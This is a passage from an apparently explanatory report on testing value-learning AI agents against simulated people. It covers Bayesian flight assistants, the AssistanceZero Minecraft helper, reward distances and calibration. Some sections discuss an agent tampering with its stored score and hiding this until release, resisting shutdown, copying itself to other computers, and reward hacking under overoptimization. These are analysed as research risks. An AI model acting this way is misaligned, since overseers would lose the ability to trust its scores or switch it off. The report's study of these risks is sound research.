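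Gemma had trouble using preferences as well as inferring them. When Qiu and colleagues gave it a written description of the customer's preferences, taken from the Bayesian Assistant, it still recommended the right flight only 38% of the time.

They then trained three small models on 6,240 transcripts, ten for each customer. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight that the customer was about to choose. In the other, it gave the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including the wrong ones. The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant did better, even though about 40% of its recommendations across the five rounds were wrong. The results for Gemma are below.

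| Task | Untrained | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |

The Bayesian Assistant's recommendations are sometimes wrong, but they make better training material than recommendations that are always right. Suppose a customer first chooses a cheap, slow flight. Customers who like low prices would choose it, but so would some who like long flights, and they will want different things in the next round. In transcripts of right answers, the same opening therefore leads to different recommendations, depending on values that the model cannot see and so cannot learn to use. The Bayesian Assistant makes the same recommendation whenever it has seen the same choices and faces the same options, so a model can learn to reproduce its rule.

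This explanation is probably incomplete. Given enough right answers to train on, a model could learn how often each recommendation is correct and pick the most likely one, which should bring it close to the Bayesian Assistant. But Qiu and colleagues found no significant improvement when they tried more training examples.

They ruled out two simpler explanations. The first was that any wrong answers would help, by preventing the model from memorising its examples. When they replaced 40% of the right answers with random wrong ones, Gemma's accuracy was 45%, far below 76%. The second was that the Bayesian Assistant passed on its prior, which correctly assumed that all the customers were equally common. But when they gave the Assistant a prior based on Gemma's own assumptions, the trained model still reached 71%, and with a prior that reversed those assumptions it reached 66%.

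A model can learn the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the preferences as well as its recommendations. Gemma reached 78% accuracy with this combined training, close to the limit of 81%.

The hotel and shopping results in the table come from models trained only on flights. The hotel task resembles the flight task, with four numerical features, but the shopping task is more realistic. It uses descriptions of real products, and a customer might want a machine-washable shirt or a bed with drawers. A Bayesian Assistant would be hard to build for this task because there are too many possible preferences to list. A model trained directly on shopping reached 84%, compared with Gemma's 73%, so much, but not all, of what Gemma learned from flights carried over. The three kinds of training ranked in the same order for the Llama and Qwen models on all three tasks.

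Qiu and colleagues then recruited 500 people as customers. Each person stated their preferences, then chose a flight from each of five sets. Every assistant that had done well on simulated customers was much less accurate with these people, whose choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. As in the school-choice experiments, the mismatch doesn't show whether people's statements or their choices better reflected their values.

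The models trained on the Bayesian Assistant still improved from round to round and beat those trained on right answers. Untrained models started well, because most real people do want cheap flights, as the models assumed, but they did not learn from the choices. The trained models even did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself. It assumes that people never choose by mistake, so a single careless choice can permanently rule out a person's true preferences. The language models had copied its reasoning only approximately, which seems to have made them less sensitive to such mistakes. They also held up better when the researchers made simulated customers choose a wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time.

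### Scoring the agent on how much it helps

An agent can estimate someone's values well and still be little use to them. Another approach is to reward the agent for helping and let it work out for itself what it needs to know. The usual mathematical description of this is an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant act in the same surroundings and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. Both try to maximise

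J = expected sum over steps t of γ^(t−1) × R(situation, person's action, assistant's action; θ)

Here θ stands for the person's true values, and γ again sets how much future rewards count. The person can act on θ, but the assistant can act only on what it has seen so far. The assistant gets no direct reward for a correct estimate, but it can usually help more if it knows what the person wants, so learning about θ increases its reward indirectly.

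Companies usually train chatbots by having people rate their answers and rewarding the answers rated highly, so a chatbot can be rewarded for fooling the raters. In an assistance game, an assistant that does a bad job gets a low reward even if the person is delighted with it. Calculating that reward requires knowing θ, the person's true values, which is why researchers use simulated people.

If the simulated person's behaviour follows a fixed human model, the game becomes an ordinary planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden. Such problems are hard to solve, and earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10^400. It takes place in their version of Minecraft, where the person has a blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. The building area has 1,100 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, counting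 air. No computer could check 10^400 houses one by one, as the Bayesian Assistant could with 624 customers.

The assistant receives a reward of 1 for each block it places or removes correctly and −1 for each it places or removes incorrectly. If it is right with probability p, its expected reward per block is 2p − 1. This is positive only if the assistant is right more than half the time, which an untrained assistant rarely is.

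This was a serious obstacle for PPO, a widely used method of learning by trial and error. Early in training, the assistant mostly lost points when it placed blocks, and it ended up doing almost nothing. The simulated builder took 200 actions alone and 203 with the assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which made it slightly more active. They warn that this changes the game in a dangerous way, because the assistant could gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

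### How AssistanceZero works

The method that worked, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the house's blueprint from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can search because it has the rules, including what each move leads to and who has won. In an assistance game, the next situation depends on what the person does and the reward depends on the blueprint. The assistant is given neither the person's next action nor the blueprint, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both.

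The network reads everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs.

| Output | Prediction | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chance of each block type at each location in the finished house | The hidden blueprint |
| Person | Chance of each possible next action by the person | What the simulated person did |
| Value | Total reward still to come | The reward that followed |
| Policy | Chance that the assistant should take each action | The choices made by the search |

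To choose an action, the search considers a possible move, uses the goal output to estimate its reward and the person output to guess the response, and then repeats this for further moves. During training, the assistant plays many games, and the training program adjusts the network to reduce the following loss, in which each λ sets the weight of one term:

loss = λ₁ × (gap between the policy output and the search's choices) + λ₂ × (error in the value output)² − λ₃ × log P(true blueprint) − λ₄ × log P(person's actual action) + λ₅ × (change from earlier goal predictions)

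The blueprint term uses the true values as labels, much as supervised reward inference does. If the goal output gives the correct block a 90% chance, that block adds 0.11 to the loss before weighting. At a 10% chance, it adds 2.3. Laidlaw and colleagues added the last term because the goal output tended to fit the houses it had seen most recently. This term penalises the goal output for moving too far from the predictions it made when the assistant first played those games.

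With AssistanceZero's help, the same simulated builder needed 158 actions instead of 200 and completed 80% of the house instead of 71%. The assistant built about 27% of the house itself. AssistanceZero did equally well when the researchers switched off the search after training and used the policy output alone, so the network had learned to act well without looking ahead.

### Choosing whom to practise with

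These results came from one simulated builder, cloned from recordings of real players. An assistant trained with an unrealistic partner might be useless to anyone else, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build by maximising reward, three were clones, and three combined cloning with planning. The clones and hybrids differed in whether they learned from recordings of people building alone, with a human assistant, or both. The table gives the results for the two reward-maximisers and the clone and hybrid trained on both kinds of recording.

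| Builder | Prediction error on people building alone (lower is better) | House completed in 5 minutes | House completed in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximiser (PPO) | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
| Reward-maximiser (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Clone with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 95% |

The prediction error is the average of −log P(what the person did). Both reward-maximisers built far too fast and predicted people badly, although Laidlaw and colleagues had trained the PPO version to approximate Boltzmann choice. The clone predicted individual actions best, but it fell behind the pace of real people as its errors accumulated. Adding planning brought its pace close to theirs and made its predictions slightly worse.

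They then trained an assistant with each of the eight builders and tested it with the other seven. The assistants trained with the hybrids generally did best. A simulated person that predicts each action slightly less well can therefore be a better training partner, perhaps because the assistant also has to learn how a whole building session unfolds.

### AssistanceZero with simulated and real builders

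In the final comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues tested an assistant trained with the best hybrid against two assistants modelled on common AI products. The first works like autocomplete. It learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions with the blueprints removed, and it places a block when it is confident that the person was about to place it. The second started as the first and then learned to imitate recordings of an expert human helper.

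The simulated builder needed 245 actions alone, 240 with the autocomplete assistant and 241 with the imitator. With AssistanceZero it needed 179, and the two finished slightly more of the house. The imitator may have had too few examples to learn from, since the expert appeared in only half of the 18 recorded sessions. AssistanceZero could train for any number of sessions because its partner was a program.

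Real participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in random order. Their average helpfulness ratings on a five-point scale were 3.1 for AssistanceZero, 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

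Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest. The researchers had not programmed this behaviour. It follows from predicting the person's goal, because someone who removes one block from the top row probably doesn't want the others there either. However, the researchers supplied the blueprints, so the study shows that the assistant could infer a goal someone had been given, but doesn't show that it could infer what people want for themselves.

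Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a chatbot this way. A language model would play a user with a hidden task, the messages would be the actions, and another model that had read the task description would judge whether the chatbot had completed it. The chatbot would have a reason to ask questions when the task was unclear, and less reason to mislead the user, because the user wouldn't be the judge. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished code must pass. But role-playing simulators often fail to act on their instructions. If the simulated user ignores the task description but the judge follows it, the chatbot will lose points for helping with what the user asked for.

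### Training a general skill

AssistanceZero learned to help build houses. A more ambitious plan is to train one agent on a huge variety of simulated users and surroundings until it learns the general skill of working out what somebody values, which it could then apply to real people. The precedent is AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Nobody could write down what makes a good move in Go, but a computer can easily check who has won, and that was enough for the program to learn from. Nobody can write down human values either, but a computer can score how well an agent has served a simulated user whose values are known.

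The plan scores the agent by the simulated user's initial values, so the agent cannot raise its score by changing a user who wants a cup of tea into one who wants nothing.

The same scoring is meant to make the agent safe to switch off. An agent rewarded only for making tea has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off before the tea is ready. A user who wants tea does not want the agent to resist being switched off, so an agent scored by the user's values would lose points for resisting. This works only if the researcher has given the simulated users values that cover such situations. Fixing the score at the start also has a drawback, because real people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and the agent would earn nothing for respecting that.

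The agent no longer receives a score when it leaves the simulation, because real people have no stored values to look up. It may not need one if it has learned how to infer values, since its estimate can then guide what it does next, even while it continues to learn other things about the world. But if the estimate is slightly wrong, the agent will get better at pursuing the wrong values as it grows more capable. Training it to a human level before release would avoid some of this problem, but would require running a very capable agent before anyone knows whether it is safe.

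The agent might also learn the wrong goal from a correct score. Suppose the computer stores the score in its memory. An agent that aims to help the user and an agent that aims to make the stored number large will behave identically as long as helping is the only way to raise the number. They will behave differently only when the second agent finds a way to change the memory directly.

One answer is that the agent won't learn to tamper because training never rewards it, just as AlphaGo never learned to arrange its stones into a smiley face. However, an agent with either goal would get full marks in training, so researchers can't tell from the marks which goal it has learned. They could watch for attempts to tamper, but this would catch a careless agent and miss one that waited until its release.

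A related problem is that, outside the simulation, an agent might be able to take new actions, such as copying itself to other computers or influencing people in ways that no simulated user experienced. Training can partly prepare it for this. A second program could search for users and situations that the agent handles badly, and the simulation could include ways of altering the user, so that the agent learns that using them doesn't increase its reward. Neither measure covers possibilities that the simulation can't represent. The robots that Schwarzer and colleagues trained had a small version of this problem when they wandered into places without labelled rewards.

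The missing score seems to be the least serious of these problems. The language models trained on simulated flight customers and the Minecraft assistant both helped real people without being told anyone's values. But neither could tamper with its score or do much beyond its task, so their success provides little evidence about the other two problems.

### Larger simulated worlds

Jake Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022) proposes simulations on a much larger scale. Societies of AI agents would grow up, cooperate and compete in sealed worlds, and researchers would look for designs whose agents learn the values of others and act on them. The tests would put agents in situations where their choices affect others who want something different.

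Here the score comes mainly from human judges, who watch the agents and can inspect their thoughts. Simpler AI systems would learn to predict the judges' ratings so that more agents could be tested. The ratings never enter the simulated world, and the agents don't know they are in a simulation, so they can't learn to perform for the judges. Researchers would use the ratings to decide which designs to develop further. This may not remove the problem entirely, because a design that merely looks altruistic would also get good ratings and be kept.

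In the most elaborate test, one agent gains enormous power and must choose whether to give up its own life to revive all the others or rule forever to their detriment. Cannell also suggests copying the other agents out of several finished worlds and asking which world they would like to return to. This second method comes closer to scoring an agent by the values of those it affected, because they do the judging themselves.

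Such worlds would need a lot of computing power, and it is hard to say how large they must be. A village might be enough to show whether an agent harms its neighbours, but not how it would treat foreigners. The designers would also have to withhold knowledge of computers and simulations so that the agents don't discover they are in a simulation. Each omission makes the test less like the world in which the agent will eventually work.

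## How an estimate is scored against the true values

A researcher who knows a simulated person's true values still has to decide how to compare them with the agent's estimate. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other can give a harmless estimate a worse score than a harmful one.

Suppose a simulated traveller has true weights of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration. One agent's scaled estimate, (−0.6, −0.3), is the true weights multiplied by 0.6. Another agent's skewed estimate, (−0.9, −0.7), makes duration too important relative to price. The straight-line distance from the true weights is √(0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.45 for the scaled estimate and √(0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.22 for the skewed one, so the skewed estimate looks better. The agents then choose between flight V, with price 0.6 and duration 0.4, and flight W, with price 0.3 and duration 0.9.

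| Weights | Reward of V | Reward of W | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (−1, −0.5) | −0.80 | −0.75 | W |
| Scaled (−0.6, −0.3) | −0.48 | −0.45 | W |
| Skewed (−0.9, −0.7) | −0.82 | −0.90 | V |

The scaled estimate shrinks every reward by the same proportion, so it ranks this pair and every other pair correctly. The agent with the skewed estimate books V, so the traveller loses −0.75 − (−0.80) = 0.05 of true value. This loss from acting on the estimate instead of the true values is the regret.

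*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that an estimate can be close to the true values and still be exactly backwards. If the true weights are (−0.01, −0.005) and the agent estimates (0.01, 0.005), the distance is only 0.02, but the agent picks the worse flight every time.

### Values that behaviour cannot tell apart

Values are identifiable if enough behaviour would single them out, but often no amount would. For example, doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every Boltzmann choice probability unchanged, as does adding the same constant to the reward of every flight. It makes little sense to mark an agent down for missing such differences, since it could not have learned them.

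Decisions with several steps allow a less obvious change called potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives each situation a number, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 at a railway station and 0 everywhere else. The person now gets an extra 9 for arriving at the station and loses 10 for leaving it. If they leave one step later, that loss is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 at the time they arrive, so the detour gains them nothing. If they stay forever, they lose 1 at every step, which also adds up to 9 after discounting. An optimal planner therefore behaves as before, although some rewards have changed by 10. A planner that looked only one step ahead would go to the station for the bonus.

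Moving reward between chance outcomes also leaves plans unchanged if the expected reward stays the same. For example, a reward of 1 for certain can be replaced with a reward of 2 half the time, as long as the chance stays at one half. Skalse and colleagues build on a proof that two reward functions rank every possible way of behaving identically if and only if they differ only by these changes and by multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

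Some differences between the estimate and the true values don't show in the person's behaviour so far but could matter later. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C, and always goes to A. An agent that estimates the order as A, C, B will also go to A, so nobody will notice the mistake. If A closes, the agent will go to C, the person's least favourite. A good score should count a mistake like this one, but ignore differences that can never affect a decision.

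### Scoring choices and probabilities

One way to ignore harmless differences is to score the agent on held-out choices, which it did not see while forming its estimate. If prices and durations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the scaled estimate ranks every random pair of flights correctly and the skewed estimate ranks 94% correctly. The researcher should compare these rankings with the traveller's true preferences where possible, because even the true weights would not predict every Boltzmann choice.

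Agreement on choices counts all mistakes equally. Choosing V over W based on the skewed estimate leaves the traveller only 0.05 worse off. But the same estimate would also lead to choosing an instant flight with price 0.77 over a free flight with duration 1, which leaves the traveller 0.27 worse off. Regret reflects this difference, but it depends on which flights are on offer, so an estimate can have no regret for months and then a lot when the timetable changes.

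An agent that reports a posterior instead of a single estimate can also be scored on the probability it gave to the true values, usually as −log(probability), where lower is better. An agent that gives them a probability of 0.77 scores 0.26, and one that gives them 0.23 scores 1.47. This penalises an agent for being confident and wrong about the values, even if its next booking happens to be right. A separate test, called calibration, checks whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right across many people.

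Differences in weights that never change a customer's choices also affect this score. The flight task that Qiu and colleagues designed has 624 possible customers, and 160 of them have weights exactly double or half those of another customer. The two customers in each pair always choose the same flight, so the Bayesian Assistant, which starts with equal probabilities, can never give either more than 50%. The researcher can correct for this by adding up the probabilities of all the customers who would always make the same choices.

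### Distances that ignore harmless differences

A reward distance compares two reward functions directly, without first training an agent to act on them. Gleave and colleagues designed one called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It starts by removing any potential shaping, replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γ × R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ × R(S, A, S′)]

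The capital letters S, A and S′ in the brackets stand for random situations and actions. If shaping adds 9 to the reward for arriving at the station, it also subtracts 10 from the reward for every step that leaves the station. The first term in the brackets averages the rewards for those leaving steps and multiplies the average by γ, which cancels the 9.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen collection of steps. Correlation ignores scale, so multiplying all the rewards by 0.6 makes no difference. The distance is

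D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

This is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exactly opposite ones. A single booking has no later steps, so there is no shaping to remove and only the correlation is left. The table gives all the scores for the two estimates, again assuming prices and durations are spread evenly.

| Score | Scaled estimate | Skewed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 0.45 | 0.22 |
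| Random pairs ranked correctly | 100% | 94% |
| EPIC distance | 0 | 0.10 |
| Regret on V and W | 0 | 0.05 |
| Largest regret on any pair | 0 | 0.28 |

Gleave and colleagues proved that regret can't exceed the EPIC distance multiplied by a constant. The constant is larger if the chosen collection under-represents the steps that an optimal agent would take. The bound also holds in surroundings the agent has never seen. But a large distance does not always mean high regret. For example, if the next situation is random regardless of what the agent does, all behaviour is equally good, so even a very inaccurate estimate causes no regret.

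STARC, the family of distances that Skalse and colleagues designed, works in both directions because it measures reward functions in particular surroundings. It removes shaping and the redistribution of rewards between chance outcomes, divides each reward function by its size, and measures how far apart the results are. Skalse and colleagues proved that

L × distance ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U × distance

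where L and U are positive constants. Worst-case regret means the loss from the worst switch in behaviour that the estimate would approve of, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible behaviour. They also showed that EPIC gives no such upper limit when regret is measured this way.

Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with actual regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC distances are harder to measure in larger tasks. For a simulated robot arm, the distances estimated from samples were inaccurate but in the right order. The estimate was about 0.90 for a reward function equivalent to the true one, which should have had a distance of 0. It was 1.38 for a random reward function and 1.71 for the opposite of the true one.

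Exact calculation can also be impractical. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, a 2025 paper on these measures, notes that computing EPIC exactly requires the reward of every possible step, which is possible only in small environments.

### Recovering the value systems of simulated agents

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) tests both whether an estimate's numbers match the true ones and whether the estimate is equivalent to the truth. It defines a value system as how a person weighs several named values against each other. Its simulated firefighters weigh professionalism against proximity (saving as many lives as possible). Its simulated drivers weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency as they cross part of Shanghai's road network.

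A neural network first learns what each value means from pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of steps such as a drive across the city. Each pair has a label showing how much better one trajectory serves the value, because a label showing only which is better would not show how to trade one value against another. A second program then infers each agent's weights from its behaviour.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of trajectories and checked whether the estimated and true value systems ranked each pair the same way, treating near-equal trajectories as ties. The estimated weights for the firefighters were almost identical to the true ones, with (0.4, 0.6) estimated as (0.401, 0.601), and agreement was above 99% for all six value systems tested.

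The drivers' weights were harder to estimate. One driver had true weights of 0 on sustainability, 0.33 on comfort and 0.67 on efficiency, and the program estimated 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Faster roads also tend to use less fuel, so a driver who cares about time often takes the same route as one who cares about the environment. A driver with the estimated weights would take the same routes to the destination as one with the true weights from every starting point, except where two routes were equally good. Observing more of these trips would therefore not have corrected the estimate.

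Agreement on random pairs was 95.0% for this driver, the lowest of the ten, and 99.8% for the highest. The remaining 5% is a real difference in values that the driver's best routes do not reveal, and it could matter if a road closed or the destination changed. The program's task was also unusually easy because it received the exact frequency with which each agent would take each action, whereas an observer of real drivers would have to estimate those frequencies from a limited number of trips.

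### Testing the estimate in new surroundings

A stricter test is to train a new agent on the same estimate in changed surroundings. Gleave and colleagues did this with a simulated object that has to get around a wall to reach a goal. They learned reward functions in one maze and then moved the wall so that an agent repeating its old route would hit it. The table shows how much true reward new agents earned in each maze; numbers closer to zero are better. The EPIC distances are calculated from the steps of an agent moving at random.

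| Reward function | EPIC distance from truth | True reward, original maze | True reward, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial method, situations only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial method, situations and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

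The adversarial methods train an agent and a reward function together. Those agents earned −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, about as much as an agent trained on the true reward. But new agents trained from scratch on the learned reward functions failed in both mazes, so the first agents' scores did not show that the learned values were accurate.

Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function, Mirage, to score misleadingly well on their own distance measure. It matches the true reward everywhere except at one remote spot, where it gives more reward than at the goal. Random movement rarely reaches that spot, so the measured distance is tiny, but an agent that optimises Mirage goes there instead of to the goal. When the researchers mixed random movement with expert movement, which gets around the wall, the distance rose to 0.40. Even when a researcher knows all the true values, a score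 can't reveal errors in places the test data doesn't cover.

### When optimising harder makes things worse

Mirage is an extreme case of what happened to Schwarzer and colleagues' robots, which went to places where the predicted reward was too high. When an agent optimises a flawed estimate of a real person's values, the estimated reward can keep rising while the true value falls unnoticed. With a simulated person, the researcher can plot both the estimated reward and the true value.

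Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first measured this carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model is a language model trained to score answers as a person would. The researchers used a large one, which they called the gold model, in place of the human, so its scores were the true values by definition. The gold model labelled which answer in each pair was better, and smaller proxy models were trained to predict those labels. The researchers then optimised against the proxies. In one method, best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the answer the proxy scores highest is kept, so a larger n means harder optimisation.

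The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n it closely followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b are fitted constants and d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. More precisely, d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

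Choosing answers with higher estimates still raises the true value on average if the estimate is the true value plus unrelated noise and both follow a bell curve. If the noise varies as much as the true value does, the true value rises on average by half as much as the estimate. For the true value to fall as the estimate rises, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as being largest among the answers with the highest estimates.

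Some wrong estimates never cause the true reward to fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of an estimate that is too high by the same amount everywhere, which still ranks every answer correctly. The scaled estimate of the traveller's weights is safe for the same reason. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation increases, so if it has risen and then started to fall, further optimisation will not raise it again.

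More recent models show the same rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to answer medical questions, using a weaker AI judge to score its answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge also scored the model on a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score on the same questions climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 percentage points from its peak. The stronger judge can make mistakes too, so this is weaker evidence than a test with known values. But a judge that was too harsh by a constant amount would lower every score equally, which would not cause the decline.

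The safe amount of optimisation depends on how much the agent knows about the person. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved for a simplified model that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence the agent is allowed, M is the number of comparisons it has learned from, σ is how widely true rewards vary, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and may do harm. More data raises the limit very slowly. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises it by 37%.

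Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, using a large gold model in place of the human. The highest true reward grew roughly as the square root of log M, as predicted, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. An agent that has seen only a few of someone's choices should therefore stay fairly close to ordinary behaviour, even if its estimate strongly favours something unusual.

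### Scoring what the agent represents internally

An agent may have worked out what someone wants without acting on it, and a score based on its actions would not reflect this. Researchers have therefore tried to read the estimate directly from the agent's neural network.

An early paper, *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020), trained an agent to collect apples near a simulated human who got angry and took apples back if the agent took too many. The agent did better if it could tell when this was about to happen. Wichers then trained a classifier on the agent's internal activations, with only 50 labelled examples, to predict whether the human was satisfied. It scored 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a classifier that used the image of the scene scored 0.80. When the agent lost nothing if the human took apples, a classifier trained on its activations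 scored only 0.79, which suggests that the agent had learned about the human's anger because it needed to avoid that loss.

A 2021 follow-up found no such advantage in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. The classifier had to tell whom a simulated human was attacking, and it did no better with the agent's activations than with the image on the screen.

These classifiers predicted only whether a person was satisfied. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's internal beliefs with the exact posterior. They used two flight assistants that Qiu and colleagues had trained, one on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations and the other on right answers. They first measured Bayes accuracy, the share of a model's recommendations that match the Bayesian Assistant's.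 The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.84, and the model trained on right answers scored 0.69.

Beliefs were measured with probes, simple formulas trained to estimate the posterior from a model's activations. Each estimate was scored by its KL divergence from the exact posterior, where lower is better.

| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant | Trained on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes accuracy of recommendations | 0.84 | 0.69 |
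| Error in decoded beliefs after four rounds | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Error in decoded beliefs after five rounds | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Bayes accuracy if a formula acts on the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

For the last row, Tsvilodub and colleagues chose a flight by applying the Bayesian Assistant's formula to the beliefs decoded from each model. This barely helped the Bayesian-trained model, which was already using its beliefs well. The other model improved by 0.09, so it had information about the customer that it was not using.

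A probe can also find information that a model doesn't use in its decisions. To check for this, Tsvilodub and colleagues replaced part of a model's activations with a pattern typical of a particular preference, such as a liking for low prices. They measured how often the recommendation correctly changed or stayed the same. The Bayesian-trained model scored 0.77, while the model trained on right answers scored 0.52, close to chance. Patterns from the Bayesian-trained model raised the other model's score to 0.61, still well below 0.77, so better beliefs explain only part of the difference between the models.

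## How sure an agent may be after a few observations

An agent working for a real customer has to judge from the customer's behaviour alone whether it knows enough to book a flight or should wait for more evidence.

The agent can use its posterior to judge how sure it may be. In the traveller example, three choices of the cheap, slow flight X made the agent 97% confident that the traveller cares about price. Each choice of X multiplies the odds by exp(1.2), or about 3.3, so a fourth would raise the agent's confidence to 99%.

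The agent's confidence rises this quickly because X and Y have very different rewards. If their rewards differed by 0.1 instead of 0.6, each choice would multiply the odds by only 1.2, and the traveller would have to pick the cheaper flight 18 times in a row before the agent reached 97% confidence. An agent that can choose which flights to offer may therefore learn much faster than one that only watches.

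### Testing whether 97% is the right confidence

One traveller isn't enough to tell whether 97% was the right confidence, because that traveller either cares about price or doesn't. Checking calibration requires comparing many estimates with the true values. A calibrated agent is right 97% of the time when it is 97% confident, and 77% of the time when it is 77% confident.

Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 simulated travellers from the prior, so half care about price and half about duration. Each traveller makes three bookings, and the researcher groups the travellers by how often they chose X. The table shows the expected number of travellers in each group.

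| Choices of X | Travellers | Who care about price | Share | Agent's probability for price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,332 | 2,270 | 97% | 97% |
| 2 | 2,668 | 2,051 | 77% | 77% |
| 1 | 2,668 | 618 | 23% | 23% |
| 0 | 2,332 | 62 | 3% | 3% |

The agent is 97% sure that a traveller who chose X three times cares about price. This is calibrated, because 62 of the 2,332 such travellers care only about duration. If all of them had cared about price, 97% would have been too low.

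Now suppose the agent assumes β = 4 when the travellers have β = 2. After two choices of X and one of Y, it is 92% confident that the traveller cares about price, but only 77% of these travellers do. Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error, the average difference between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For this agent it is 9 percentage points.

An agent can be well calibrated without being useful. One that gave every traveller a 50% chance of caring about price would be perfectly calibrated here, even though it had learned nothing about any individual traveller.

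Calibration also applies to the whole mix of travellers, not to each type. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), a guide to statistical modelling, gives the general rule that Bayesian estimates are calibrated on average over the prior but usually not for any single true value.

### Simulation-based calibration

Most estimates are of weights that can take any value, so they don't fall into ready-made groups that can be counted. The agent usually reports its posterior as a collection of samples. Each sample is a possible set of weights, and more likely weights appear more often. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test for this case.

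1. The researcher draws a true weight from the prior.
2. A simulated traveller with that weight makes some choices.
3. The agent sees the choices and draws nine samples from its posterior.
4. The researcher counts how many of the nine fall below the true weight. This count, called the rank, is between 0 and 9.
5. The researcher repeats these steps for 1,000 travellers and plots how often each rank occurs.

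If the agent's posterior is correct, each of the ten ranks should occur about 100 times, because the true weight, given the choices, is itself a random draw from the correct posterior. It then comes from the same distribution as the other nine draws, so it is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks.

If the posterior is too narrow, the samples bunch together and the true weight often falls outside them, so ranks 0 and 9 become too common and the plot is U-shaped. If the posterior is too wide, the samples usually lie on both sides of the true weight, and the plot has a hump in the middle. If the samples are consistently too low, high ranks become too common and the plot slopes upwards.

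Talts and colleagues produced the U shape on purpose by drawing true values from a bell curve ten times as wide as the one their program assumed. The program's narrower prior made it too sure that the values were small. They also found that a fast approximation in the statistics package Stan consistently underestimated the slope of a straight-line fit, a fault nobody had planted. Each of these tests used 10,000 simulated data sets.

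One simulated person would not have been enough to test whether the program was correct. Talts and colleagues point out that a correct program can miss the true value by chance, and that a faulty one will usually appear to find it if its posterior is far too wide.

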